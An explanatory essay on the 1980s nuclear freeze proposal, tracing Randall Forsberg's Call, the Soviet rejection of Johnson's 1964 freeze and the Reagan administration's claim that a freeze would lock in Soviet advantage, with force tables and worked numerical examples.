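# The 1980s nuclear freeze proposals and the charge that a freeze locks in disadvantage

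## What was the nuclear freeze, and what would it have stopped?

The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, leaving each side's arsenal at its existing level. Randall Forsberg, an American researcher on military policy, drafted it in 1980. By 1982 a mass movement was demanding a freeze, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a much-amended version of the proposal. The two governments never negotiated one. Ronald Reagan, president from January 1981, opposed the freeze, mainly arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a halt would make its lead permanent.

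### The weapons and the treaties

Strategic weapons are the long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to strike each other's homeland. Both sides had three kinds. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were the most accurate, but they sat in hardened underground silos whose locations the enemy knew. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) were less accurate in 1980 but very hard to find. Bombers took hours to arrive, which made them poorly suited to surprise attack.

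A launcher is a silo, submarine tube or bomber that fires or drops a weapon, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive the weapon carries. For missiles, the two numbers were about the same until around 1970, when engineers began putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a separate target, an arrangement called MIRV. Michael Getler of the Washington Post, in an article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982), counted 308 Soviet SS-18s with ten warheads each, or 308 launchers and 3,080 warheads. Debaters could cite whichever number supported their case. A third measure, throw-weight, is the payload a missile can carry, which roughly indicates how many warheads it could hold, or how large they could be.

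MIRVs also made striking first look more advantageous and waiting look more dangerous. If an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo, one ten-warhead missile can destroy five missiles, each of which may carry several warheads of its own. Strategists call this ability to destroy the other side's weapons counterforce, and much of the freeze debate was about it.

The two governments had been negotiating limits since 1969. In the first agreement, SALT I of 1972, they restricted missile defenses by treaty and put a temporary ceiling on ICBM and SLBM launchers. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman 1982), a brief for members of Congress, gives the ceilings as 1,710 for the United States and 2,348 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the lower number because it had MIRVs first and led in warheads. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites can see a silo but not how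 many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,250 strategic launchers, this time including bombers, with a lower limit on MIRVed missiles. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap many launchers and the United States very few. Then Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The Senate never voted on it. Both countries largely kept to the limits, but they were holding no talks on strategic arms. Each was also developing a new generation of weapons, much of which SALT II would have allowed.

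### Forsberg's Call

Forsberg had started as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There she learned that American and Soviet negotiators had once failed to agree on a full ban on nuclear tests because one side wanted seven inspections a year and the other would accept only three. She wondered why they hadn't settled on five. By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and American peace groups were asking only their own government to stop building weapons. She advised them to ask both governments. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* quotes her as saying that if they did, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you." She began drafting in late December 1979, and in April 1980 her small institute and three religious peace organizations published the result as a booklet, "Call to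 Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982), she said the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral."

Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The freeze would also cover missiles, and new aircraft whose main purpose is nuclear delivery. She called it a "verifiable first step" toward smaller arsenals. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that opposed the freeze, printed the core of her proposal in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982).

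So short a text leaves a great deal open, and the campaign never issued an authoritative detailed version. The nearest thing is an article by Forsberg in Scientific American in November 1982, which the National Academies, in *The Nuclear Freeze* (1985), used as their guide to what she meant. Under her freeze both countries would stop:

- making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons
- testing nuclear explosives
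- fabricating and assembling warheads
- testing, producing and deploying any missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead
- testing, producing and deploying new types of nuclear bomber, or more of the old types

For the United States, a freeze would have meant no MX (a new ten-warhead ICBM), no Trident II (a submarine missile accurate enough to threaten silos), no B-1 or Stealth bomber, no further cruise missiles on bombers and submarines, and none of the Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles that NATO planned to put in Western Europe from late 1983. For the Soviet Union, it would have meant no more SS-20s (the medium-range missiles facing Europe and Asia), no new missile for the Typhoon submarines, and no successor to the existing bombers. Lowenthal and Freedman estimate that the freeze would have covered at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion Reagan requested for strategic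 forces in fiscal 1983.

A freeze would still have allowed a lot of work on nuclear forces. Each side could have repaired its weapons, replaced worn-out missiles with others of the same model, and built new submarines one for one, so long as they carried existing missiles. The frozen forces would not have deteriorated quickly. Supporters pointed to the last B-52 bombers, which the Air Force received in the early 1960s and expected to fly into the 1990s or beyond. The Air Force still flies some of them. Warheads were a little harder to maintain because many depend on tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years, so the freeze would have needed an exception for a few reactors to make more.

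Two of the gaps were more awkward. The first was that many fighter aircraft can carry either ordinary or nuclear bombs. Forsberg offered several solutions, including replacing such aircraft one for one, or leaving them out of the freeze and controlling only their warheads. The second was that the freeze did not cover non-nuclear defenses, so the Soviet Union could have kept improving its air defenses while the American bomber fleet stopped improving. Supporters considered this a minor problem, but critics thought it was serious, and the House added air defenses to its own version of the freeze in 1983.

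### Parity, completeness and cuts

Forsberg's premise was that the two arsenals were roughly equal. The United States had more warheads and bombers, while the Soviet Union had more and bigger missiles. Supporters of the freeze held that these differences about canceled out, which made 1980 an unusually good moment to stop. They also held that each country had many times the weapons needed to destroy the other's cities. If so, a moderate lead in missiles hardly matters, and a freeze is acceptable even without parity. Otherwise, the case for a freeze depends on the two arsenals being roughly equal. The campaign used both claims, but it emphasized parity to Congress and the voters, so its opponents attacked that claim.

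Forsberg counted more than 50,000 nuclear weapons in the American and Soviet arsenals and plans for another 20,000. She thought a freeze was urgent because the next generation would be accurate enough for counterforce, or attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. She feared that MX, Trident II and Pershing II would threaten Soviet missiles in their silos, that the Soviet Union would build weapons to match, and that in a crisis each government would be under pressure to launch before it lost its forces. A freeze in the early 1980s would have come before most of these weapons were deployed.

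She had several reasons for covering everything at once. If an agreement stops only deployment, a country can keep stockpiling weapons and deploy them all when the agreement breaks down. If it stops only one class of weapon, money and engineers move to the classes still allowed, which was her complaint about SALT. A ban on tests keeps new designs from maturing. Supporters also liked that, after years without test flights, generals would lose confidence that their missiles could hit silos precisely enough for a first strike, while remaining sure that they could hit a city. In the abstract of her Scientific American article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, she adds that a complete halt is easier to check than a partial one, because an inspector who sees any production at all has found a violation. A complete halt is also easier to draft, because a partial agreement must carefully define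 whatever it permits.

Her case against half-measures was strong, but it also made the proposal much harder to negotiate, because a comprehensive freeze would cover warhead factories, which no arms agreement had yet done.

The last step in the argument was that a halt would open the way to cuts. Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon and the freeze's leading advocate in his party, compared the arms race to a freight train, which has to stop before it can reverse. This seems to me the weakest link, if "me" may be

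 stretched to cover anyone who asks why a government content with the frozen numbers would then agree to lower them. A freeze takes away a reason to build. It does not supply a reason to scrap, and the Call had no timetable for reductions and no obligation to make them.

### Freeze, ceiling, moratorium, reduction

People in the 1980s used these words loosely, so a numerical example makes the disputes easier to follow. In this example, country A has 1,000 missiles and country B has 1,400.

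| Arrangement | A | B | What may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1,000 | 1,400 | Only repair and like-for-like replacement |
| Ceiling of 1,500 | Up to 1,500 | Up to 1,500 | Both may build, and both may swap old models for new |
| Moratorium on deployment, declared by B | No limit | 1,400 for as long as B chooses | A may build; B may resume |
| Reduction to 800 | 800 | 800 | A scraps 200 and B scraps 600; newer models depend on the terms |

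The freeze preserves B's lead of 400 missiles, while the ceiling lets A build enough to catch up. This is a simple example of the charge that a freeze locks in disadvantage. The charge has force only if the 400 missiles matter and A would actually have closed the gap.

Actual agreements mix the types. SALT I put ceilings on launchers, but the negotiators set them close to what each side had or was building, so the National Academies class it as a partial freeze. SALT II set a ceiling low enough to force one side to make reductions. Brezhnev declared a moratorium in March 1982, when he announced that he was halting SS-20 deployment in the European part of the Soviet Union. Newspapers called it a freeze, but it was unilateral and conditional.

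### From three districts to a third of the electorate

Hatfield had proposed a freeze before Forsberg, in a 1979 amendment to SALT II that lapsed when the Senate set the treaty aside. The Call attracted little notice until November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts considered a freeze question that activists had put on the ballot. It won 59 percent of the vote on the day Reagan won the presidency. Randy Kehler, who helped run that campaign and later coordinated the national one, concluded that a vote for Reagan was not necessarily a vote for the arms race.

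In March 1981 peace groups met in Washington and made the freeze their common strategy. Much of the support they then gained was a reaction to the new Reagan administration. Its officials talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war, the defense budget rose steeply, and strategic arms talks did not resume until the middle of 1982. By late March 1982, according to Time, 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures had passed freeze resolutions. On 12 June, during a United Nations session on disarmament, about a million people came to a rally in New York for which organizers had hoped to draw 200,000.

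The ballots of autumn 1982 were the movement's high point, but sources count them differently. Lowenthal and Freedman give 28 ballots in November, with 25 wins, counting states, cities and counties together. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, from the Heritage Foundation, lists only the eight states that passed a measure on 2 November: California, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon and Rhode Island. Later histories cover the whole autumn, including Wisconsin's September vote, and list votes in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, with defeats in one state and three localities. By that count, about a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote. The figure of 28 appears to be an early tally that left out many of the smaller places.

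None of these votes bound anyone in Washington. Californians, for example, instructed their governor to write to the president. The votes measured public opinion, and support for a freeze was conditional. In a 1982 New York Times/CBS News poll reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, 72 percent of Americans favored a freeze with the Soviet Union, but only 30 percent still wanted one if it might leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger.

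### Main events, 1979–1983

- **June 1979:** Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II.
- **December 1979:** NATO decides to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe. Soviet troops invade Afghanistan.
- **January 1980:** Carter asks the Senate to suspend work on SALT II.
- **April 1980:** Forsberg and her allies publish the Call.
- **November 1980:** Three Massachusetts districts vote for a freeze. Reagan wins the presidency.
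- **October 1981:** Reagan announces a program to modernize American strategic forces.
- **10 March 1982:** Senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield introduce a freeze resolution.
- **June 1982:** About a million people rally in New York. US-Soviet talks on reducing strategic arms (START) open.
- **5 August 1982:** The House rejects an immediate freeze by 204 to 202.
- **2 November 1982:** Eight states pass freeze measures.
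- **4 May 1983:** The House passes an amended freeze resolution, 278 to 149.
- **October 1983:** The Soviet Union submits a freeze resolution at the United Nations. The Senate sets Kennedy's aside, 58 to 40.
- **November 1983:** The first of the new American missiles arrive in Europe.

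## Why did the Soviet Union reject an American freeze proposal in 1964?

The Soviet Union turned down an American freeze proposal eighteen years before the Reagan administration fought the freeze movement. On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson sent five proposals to the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, the main forum for arms talks, whose members were five NATO countries, five Soviet-bloc countries and eight nonaligned ones. One proposal was a "verified freeze" on the number and characteristics of strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, meaning the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. In a public statement, Johnson said the freeze would cover planes as well as missiles, and defensive weapons as well as offensive ones, and that none of his proposals was "impossible of agreement."

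Johnson had some grounds for optimism. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, set up the hot line between Washington and Moscow, and endorsed a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Both had just announced cuts in military spending. Ten days after Johnson's message, the Indian delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament counted Johnson's five proposals alongside nine new Soviet ones and said the coming months would be crucial (*Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Sixty-Second Meeting*, 1964).

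The freeze was the second choice of the officials who wrote it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which ran the negotiations, says in its official history of the Johnson years that it first wanted both sides to cut their delivery vehicles by 30 percent, but couldn't get the rest of the government to agree. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected to an earlier plan of this kind because it would give up American nuclear superiority for almost nothing. The freeze came out of the argument over the 30 percent cut, and Johnson approved it just before the conference opened.

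Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, explained the reasoning behind the freeze proposal in an interview for the Johnson Library, *Oral History Transcript* (1968). The two governments had been talking about big reductions while they kept building, which he called "putting the cart before the horse." He thought they should stop building first and then talk about reductions. Hatfield and Forsberg made the same argument to the public in the 1980s.

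### What the freeze covered

Johnson's freeze was narrower than Forsberg's. It did not touch warheads, which the United States proposed to limit separately by ending production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968), in *Arms Control Agreements*, a study that began as a contract for the agency, list what it did cover:

- land-based missiles with a range of 5,000 kilometers or more, and sea-based missiles with a range of 100 kilometers or more
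- heavy bombers, and the longer-range missiles they carried
- land-based missiles with a range of 1,000 to 5,000 kilometers
- medium bombers, and the longer-range missiles they carried
- missile defenses

The proposal would have barred both sides from producing more of these weapons or any new type. Each side could have replaced a lost or worn-out missile with another of the same type, and fired a few each year to train crews and check that the missiles still worked. Fisher admitted that officials were thinking mainly about stopping manufacture and had not specified what would happen to deployment.

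### The balance in 1964

The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies published yearly counts of the launchers each side had in service. Its 1964 figures show the gap a freeze would have preserved, and the later columns show how that gap closed.

| | US 1964 | USSR 1964 | US 1970 | USSR 1970 | US 1974 | USSR 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 834 | 200 | 1,054 | 1,300 | 1,054 | 1,575 |
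| SLBMs | 416 | 120 | 656 | 280 | 656 | 720 |
| Long-range bombers | 630 | 190 | 550 | 150 | 437 | 140 |
| Total | 1,880 | 510 | 2,260 | 1,730 | 2,147 | 2,435 |

In 1964 the United States led by almost four to one overall, and its lead in quality was even larger. Its new Minuteman ICBMs burned solid fuel and sat ready in hardened silos. Most Soviet ICBMs had to be fueled before launch, and many stood on exposed pads. The Soviet Union was developing two much better missiles, the SS-9 and the SS-11, and a freeze on new types would have stopped both before they entered service.

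Moscow led only in intermediate-range missiles. It had roughly 700, aimed mostly at Western Europe, while the United States had withdrawn the last of its own in 1963. A freeze would have preserved that lead too, but these missiles were a poor substitute for ones that could reach the United States.

### The objection to permanent inferiority

According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union would not accept measures that "preserved U.S. nuclear superiority." This is the lock-in charge, but it comes from an American account of Soviet motives. Soviet leaders had trouble making the argument openly because they had publicly claimed for years to be at least America's equals. CIA analyst Irwin Halpern noted in *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (1964) that they regarded an image of military inferiority as a serious liability.

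In Geneva, the Soviets objected that the American plan left out tactical missiles and would allow NATO's multilateral force, a planned fleet of ships with American missiles and crews from several allied countries. Moscow feared that this fleet would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. The Soviets had a point about the fleet, because Johnson's advisers had agreed among themselves that the freeze must not stop it.

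The Soviet counterproposal reflected the same concern with the balance. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wanted the two countries to destroy nearly all their delivery vehicles in the first stage of general disarmament, keeping only a small number of missiles as a "nuclear umbrella" until later. Two equal small forces would have eliminated the American lead. The United States objected that the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces in Europe would then count for more. Each government was offering to give up the kind of weapon in which the other was ahead. Gromyko's demand for deep cuts instead of a freeze was close to the Reagan administration's 1982 position that reductions should come first.

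### The objection to inspection without disarmament

The Soviet Union's other objection was to foreign inspectors. In February 1964 Johnson suggested to Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that the United States might let inspectors into some closed nuclear plants. Khrushchev ignored the suggestion in his reply, which the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered on 2 March. Dobrynin remarked that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament," according to the State Department's document collection *Arms Control and Disarmament*. He was talking about plutonium, but the principle applied just as well to a freeze, under which neither side would have scrapped anything.

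American negotiators asked for extensive inspection. Each side would declare the factories that made the frozen weapons. Inspectors would check that closed plants had shut down, return without warning, and count the replacement weapons that open plants produced. They would also watch missile and space launches, since a space rocket can be used to test missile parts. Wainhouse and colleagues estimated that this would take one or two resident inspectors per shift at each working plant and teams of five to seven at launches, with at least one observer in the control bunker until liftoff. But the United States dropped its earlier demand to verify how many weapons each side already had, which had stalled previous talks.

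Despite that concession, the Soviet side called the inspection excessive when the American delegation presented its verification plan in August. A British minister had already told Parliament on 28 July, according to Hansard (1964), that there was no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal." The Soviet ambassador in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible if the Americans gave up inspection, but he never made an offer.

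It is hard to know how much weight to give his hint. Secrecy was valuable to the weaker side, and Moscow rejected the halt in plutonium and uranium production partly because it might reveal how small the Soviet stockpile was. But the American government could probably have done without most of the inspectors. The agency considered American intelligence excellent and was readier to rely on it than the CIA or the Defense Department were. SALT I, eight years later, relied on satellites and had no inspectors. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. Inferiority therefore looks like a more serious obstacle than inspection, although both had changed by SALT I, so the case can't fully separate their effects.

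### Did anyone in Washington think Moscow would accept?

American officials seem not to have expected a quick yes. They thought an agreement would take three or four years to negotiate, and they left open whether to tie the freeze to the halt in plutonium and uranium production until the Soviet Union showed interest in either. In June 1964, as the State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting of Johnson's senior advisers shows, they had still not settled four questions about verification:

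- what controls to put on launchers
- how far to limit research and prototype testing
- what counted as a missile defense
- whether inspectors would need aerial surveillance

The expected delay before a freeze took effect reduced what the United States would have to give up. American missile forces were due to stop growing in 1967 anyway, at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 SLBMs. Had a freeze taken effect that year, the Soviet Union would have had about 590 missiles to the Americans' 1,710. The proposal was not a sham, since officials argued over its details for months and a real halt would have constrained both sides, but the Soviet Union would have given up far more than the United States.

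In March 1964, Halpern argued that Moscow still had reason to accept. He judged the Soviet strategic position "markedly inferior" and thought Khrushchev had rejected a crash missile-building program because his resources were too strained. If so, arms control would at least keep the gap from widening, since the United States could outbuild him. Halpern warned that Soviet generals might disagree, and that Moscow's negative line in Geneva might reflect an unsettled argument. He also suspected that the Soviet Union wanted to stay free to compete in missile defenses, which Johnson's proposal would have frozen.

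As his argument implies, the decision depended on whether the Soviet Union expected to catch up. A freeze is a good deal for a country that is behind if it expects to fall further behind, but a bad one if it expects to catch up. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the new leadership under Leonid Brezhnev chose to catch up.

### What refusing bought, and what it cost

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-9 and SS-11 in large numbers from 1966. American officials underestimated the size of the buildup. In December 1966 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Johnson that the Soviet Union might have between 800 and 1,100 ICBMs by 1971, but it had about 1,500 by then. Over the ten years from 1964, the Soviet Union added some 1,375 ICBMs and 600 SLBMs, while the American total stopped rising in 1967.

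As the gap narrowed, a halt became more attractive to the Americans. The Pentagon's Joint History Office describes the Joint Chiefs of Staff in these years as determined to preserve nuclear superiority, yet in January 1967 they told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that they had no objection to exploring with Moscow how to level off both sides' missile forces. Johnson pressed for talks, but the Soviet leaders put him off until the summer of 1968. When they agreed, the ABC correspondent Bill Downs argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (1968) that the Soviet general staff would never have accepted talks without a change in the military balance.

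Refusing the freeze brought Soviet leaders benefits they cared about. SALT I allowed them more missile launchers than the United States, and American presidents treated them as strategic equals. It also gave them the heavy missiles that Reagan's officials later cited, because the SS-18 went into converted SS-9 silos.

Rejecting the freeze also had large disadvantages for the Soviet Union. Johnson's proposal would have limited missile tests to training and reliability shots, so it would very probably have stopped MIRVs, which the United States first flight-tested in 1968 and deployed in 1970. The Pentagon justified them partly as an answer to Soviet missile defenses. By 1974 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, but the Americans had about three times as many strategic warheads. Soviet planners had avoided a freeze at 510 launchers against 1,880 American ones, but after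 ten years of heavy spending they faced more American warheads than before. It is debatable whether they were safer, but they were certainly no longer inferior, which seems to have been what they wanted.

### The Senate's version in 1970

The idea returned in the Senate during the SALT talks. On 9 April 1970 senators voted 72 to 6 for a resolution, led by Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, that urged President Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Each country would check the other's compliance mainly by its own means, which avoided the dispute over inspectors. Research and production could have continued, since the suspension covered only deployment.

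Many supporters of the proposed suspension wanted above all to stop MIRVs before they spread. Nixon did not make the offer, and the first MIRVed Minuteman missiles entered service in June 1970. The Soviet Union kept building and had about 450 more missiles by the time the two governments signed SALT I in 1972. A suspension in 1970 would have left the United States ahead in total launchers and slightly ahead in missiles. It would also have required the Americans to give up a technology in which they were several years ahead, which is one reason the administration preferred to keep negotiating.

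In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind, and it charged that a freeze would lock in its disadvantage. It was right about the numbers, and it later showed that it could close the gap without a freeze. An American who made the same charge in 1982 had to show both that the United States was behind and that it would catch up without a freeze.

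## What did the Reagan administration say a freeze would lock in?

Between March 1982 and May 1983, Reagan and his officials repeatedly said that a freeze would make Soviet advantages permanent. They usually ran several arguments together, only some of which depend on the Soviet Union having been ahead in 1982. The rest would hold even if the two sides had been equal.

### What officials said, and when

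The administration first objected to Brezhnev's moratorium on SS-20s. On 16 March 1982, according to the Reagan Library (1982), Reagan said it would leave 300 Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe "against nothing." His adviser Edwin Meese compared Brezhnev to a football team that leads 50 to 0 and wants to freeze the score. According to a Time article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, Reagan and Meese were overstating the case, because NATO had aircraft and submarine missiles that partly offset the Soviet ones.

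Reagan argued against the American freeze proposal at a news conference on 31 March, when Helen Thomas of United Press International asked why he didn't seek a freeze now and reductions later. According to the Reagan Library's transcript, he answered that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority," which opened a "window of vulnerability." That phrase usually meant a period in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in a first strike. He said a freeze would be dangerous and would leave Soviet leaders with no incentive to reduce their weapons.

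No recent president had admitted to being behind the Soviets, and Reagan's staff began to backtrack. The next morning Richard Burt, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, said on television that Reagan had "actually said" the Soviets had the momentum and that the trends were worrying, according to Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, but Reagan hadn't said that. On 5 April, according to the Reagan Library, he told reporters he wasn't sorry for what he had said. He called the Soviet missiles facing Europe "the greatest proof of a superiority," although those missiles couldn't reach the United States, and he agreed that America still had a deterrent.

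In a radio address on 17 April, Reagan said that a freeze "would be fine if we were equal in strategic capability. We're not" (Reagan Library). In May, Brezhnev proposed freezing strategic arms as soon as talks began. The White House replied on 18 May that a freeze would "codify existing Soviet military advantages" and remove Soviet incentives to agree to substantial cuts (Reagan Library). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger went further, saying that a freeze might tempt the Soviet Union to try nuclear blackmail or even a first strike (National Academies).

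Reagan repeated the charge in letters to the House before its vote in August. His *Address to the Nation on Strategic Arms Reduction and Nuclear Deterrence* of 22 November 1982 did not mention the freeze campaign, but it gave his fullest account of the balance and announced where he would base the MX. On 8 March 1983 he told the National Association of Evangelicals that he would agree to a freeze if it could also freeze the Soviets' "global desires." On 23 March, in the television address that launched his missile defense program, he said a freeze would make the country "less, not more" secure, as *President Reagan's SDI Speech* records. He said it would reward the Soviet buildup, stop America from replacing aging forces, and leave Soviet leaders with no reason to accept cuts once the United States could no longer catch up. When the House passed its amended resolution in May, he said it was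 greatly improved but that he still couldn't responsibly support it.

These statements were part of a political fight as well as a strategic argument. White House papers quoted in Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* show that by April 1982 Reagan's staff were already planning how to counter the freeze campaign. One aide argued that the White House had to adopt the word "freeze" itself to win over any of the movement. That helps explain why officials moved freely between arguments, and why the arguments are worth examining separately.

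### The advantage claim

The charge in its simplest form was that the Soviet Union was ahead:

1. Soviet nuclear forces are stronger than American ones today.
2. The Soviet Union could exploit that lead, either in a war or to get its way in a crisis.
3. Without a freeze, the United States would close the gap.
4. Therefore a freeze would make permanent a dangerous lead that would otherwise end.

The administration mostly tried to show that the Soviet Union was ahead. In November Reagan told viewers that the Soviet Union had a third more ICBMs than the United States and had put 60 new missile submarines to sea in 15 years, while the United States had commissioned none until 1981. His comparisons left out warheads, in which the United States led. The claim of Soviet advantage fails if the forces were equal overall, as Reagan said in his April radio address. He supported a resolution sponsored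 by Senators Jackson and Warner, who wanted a freeze only after both sides had cut to equal levels. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the basic difference between that resolution and Kennedy and Hatfield's was how each saw the balance.

The claim of Soviet advantage also depends on the Soviet Union having a lead it could use. On 31 March Reagan said that the Soviets could absorb an American retaliatory blow and "hit us again." Lowenthal and Freedman note that this differed from the usual account of the window of vulnerability and drew criticism even from people who believed in the window. In the usual account, Soviet ICBMs destroy the American ones, leaving the president with submarine missiles and bombers. The submarine missiles are too inaccurate to hit hardened military targets, so he must either attack cities, and lose his own in return, or give in. Lowenthal and Freedman judged that the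 main fear was probably political pressure based on this threat, which Weinberger called "blackmail," more than an actual attack.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, had rejected this kind of reasoning in 1969. He argued that any sane leader would see even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophe, so calculations about who would have more warheads left had little to do with how leaders decide. If he was right, the Soviets could not have used a lead of several hundred missiles for blackmail, and freezing that lead would have done the United States little harm. He told a 1982 conference in Austin that nobody could seriously claim national leadership without a convincing approach to stopping the arms race (Texas Observer, 1982).

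Officials said least about whether the United States would catch up, though the charge depends on it. Burt's remark about momentum shows why. If the Soviet Union was ahead and pulling further ahead, a freeze would have helped the United States by stopping the Soviet buildup, much as Halpern had thought in 1964 that a freeze would help Moscow. The trend was an argument against a freeze only if American programs were about to reverse it, and those programs needed money from Congress. In the week of Reagan's news conference, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to remove $2.1 billion for deploying the first 40 MX missiles. Gerald Ford, the previous Republican president, said it was "hogwash" to think that slower weapons purchases would endanger the country.

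### The timing claim

Reagan's November address also contained an argument about age. American nuclear forces dated from "before the age of microcircuits," he said, and many B-52s were older than the pilots who flew them. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* had made a similar point earlier that month, counting at least nineteen new or upgraded Soviet strategic missiles since 1971 and three American ones. The argument runs:

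1. Each side replaces its weapons in waves, and the two sides' waves come in different years.
2. The Soviet Union has just completed a wave, and the United States is about to begin one.
3. A freeze would stop both sides where they are.
4. Therefore a freeze would cost the United States more than the Soviet Union.

This argument depends on a premise about where each side is in its cycle, not on which side is ahead, so it can hold even if the forces are equal on the day of the freeze.

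A freeze could hurt the side with older weapons by preserving an existing gap or by allowing a new one to open. As a hypothetical example of the second, suppose countries A and B each start with 1,000 warheads that could reach their targets. Many of A's are on old bombers, and B keeps improving its air defenses, which the freeze doesn't cover. If the number that could reach their targets falls by 4 percent a year for A and 1 percent a year for B, then after ten years A has about 665 and B about 904.

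Now suppose nothing deteriorates, but A is about to deploy 500 new warheads and B has nothing new coming for five years. A freeze would keep both at 1,000. A wouldn't be behind, but it would give up five years in the lead.

Only the first case locks in a disadvantage. In the second, A gives up a future advantage, which is a real loss but a different complaint. Reagan mixed the two when he spoke of antiques in one sentence and the new MX in the next.

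Lowenthal and Freedman, who were writing for Congress and took no side, thought the more recent modernization of Soviet forces could matter under a freeze, because American systems would be more exposed to the uncertainties of aging. But Forsberg's freeze allowed repair and like-for-like replacement, so aging alone would have weakened American forces only slowly. Air defenses, which the freeze would not limit, were a more serious worry. Burt raised them, along with improvements in submarine warfare, in an interview published on 5 April. Hatfield replied in the same magazine that the Air Force expected the B-52 to get through Soviet air defenses until at least 1990. He was also willing to negotiate a separate limit on air defenses.

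If the timing claim is decisive, it rules out almost any freeze, because one side will nearly always be closer to its next wave of weapons and can object on that ground. In 1964 that side was the Soviet Union, whose SS-9 and SS-11 missiles were about to enter service.

### The incentive claim

Burt said there were two basic reasons to oppose a freeze. One was that it would "lock us into some military disadvantages." The other was that the administration could do better, because Soviet leaders would not take proposals for cuts seriously if they could keep what they had. The only reason they were negotiating over missiles in Europe, he said, was that NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy its own. In November Reagan compared negotiating without a modernization program to bluffing without a good hand. Their argument was:

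1. Soviet leaders will scrap weapons only to avoid something worse, above all new American weapons.
2. A freeze would cancel the new American weapons.
3. Therefore, after a freeze, Soviet leaders would have no reason to accept cuts.

Reagan usually added that the Soviets were ahead, which made the point more vivid. But the argument requires only that Soviet leaders be content with the frozen balance, which they could be even if the two sides were equal. It depends on a premise about what motivates those leaders.

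Reagan supported his argument with the history of missile defense. In 1969, he said, the Soviets had refused to negotiate a treaty banning such defenses until the Senate narrowly voted to fund an American system. His dates are wrong, since the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on strategic weapons, including missile defenses, in the summer of 1968, a year before that vote. However, the Senate had voted to fund an earlier version of the system in June 1968, so the example could still give his argument some support, though less than he suggested.

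Reagan's own account of the Soviet economy also weakens his case. At the March news conference he said that the military buildup, at the expense of consumer goods and even food, had left the Soviet Union on "a very narrow edge." A government in that position has a reason to limit arms that doesn't depend on the MX. But it may be a reason only for a freeze, since most of the money goes to building new weapons and scrapping old ones saves much less. The economic strain therefore makes it more likely that Moscow would have accepted a freeze, though it is weaker evidence that cuts would have followed.

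The freeze campaign predicted the opposite. The Texas Observer reported that the campaign's executive committee expected new American weapons to push the Soviet Union into building new weapons of its own. Kennedy called the administration's approach "voodoo arms control, which says you must have more in order to have less." In 1982 neither side could prove its prediction of how Soviet leaders would react.

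Even if the incentive claim is right, it applies only to an unconditional freeze. By the administration's own account, a freeze was worth a great deal to Moscow, so the administration could have tried to trade one for a schedule of cuts.

### The campaign's reply, and critics who accepted parity

Forsberg answered Reagan soon after the March news conference, calling the administration's case "simplistic, misleading, and selective to the point of distortion," according to the Texas Observer. She maintained, as the campaign did, that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. She said parts of both forces were vulnerable but neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, which she considered a stable balance. The executive committee added that a freeze at parity would give neither side a significant advantage.

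This reply denies both that the Soviet Union was ahead and that any lead was usable. The Texas Observer supported it with the Pentagon's annual report for fiscal 1982, which called the two countries "roughly equal in strategic nuclear power." The magazine attributed the report to Reagan's own Defense Department, but Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, had issued it in January 1981, just before Reagan took office. The report was good evidence of what the Pentagon had thought a year earlier, but it did not show that Reagan was contradicting his own officials.

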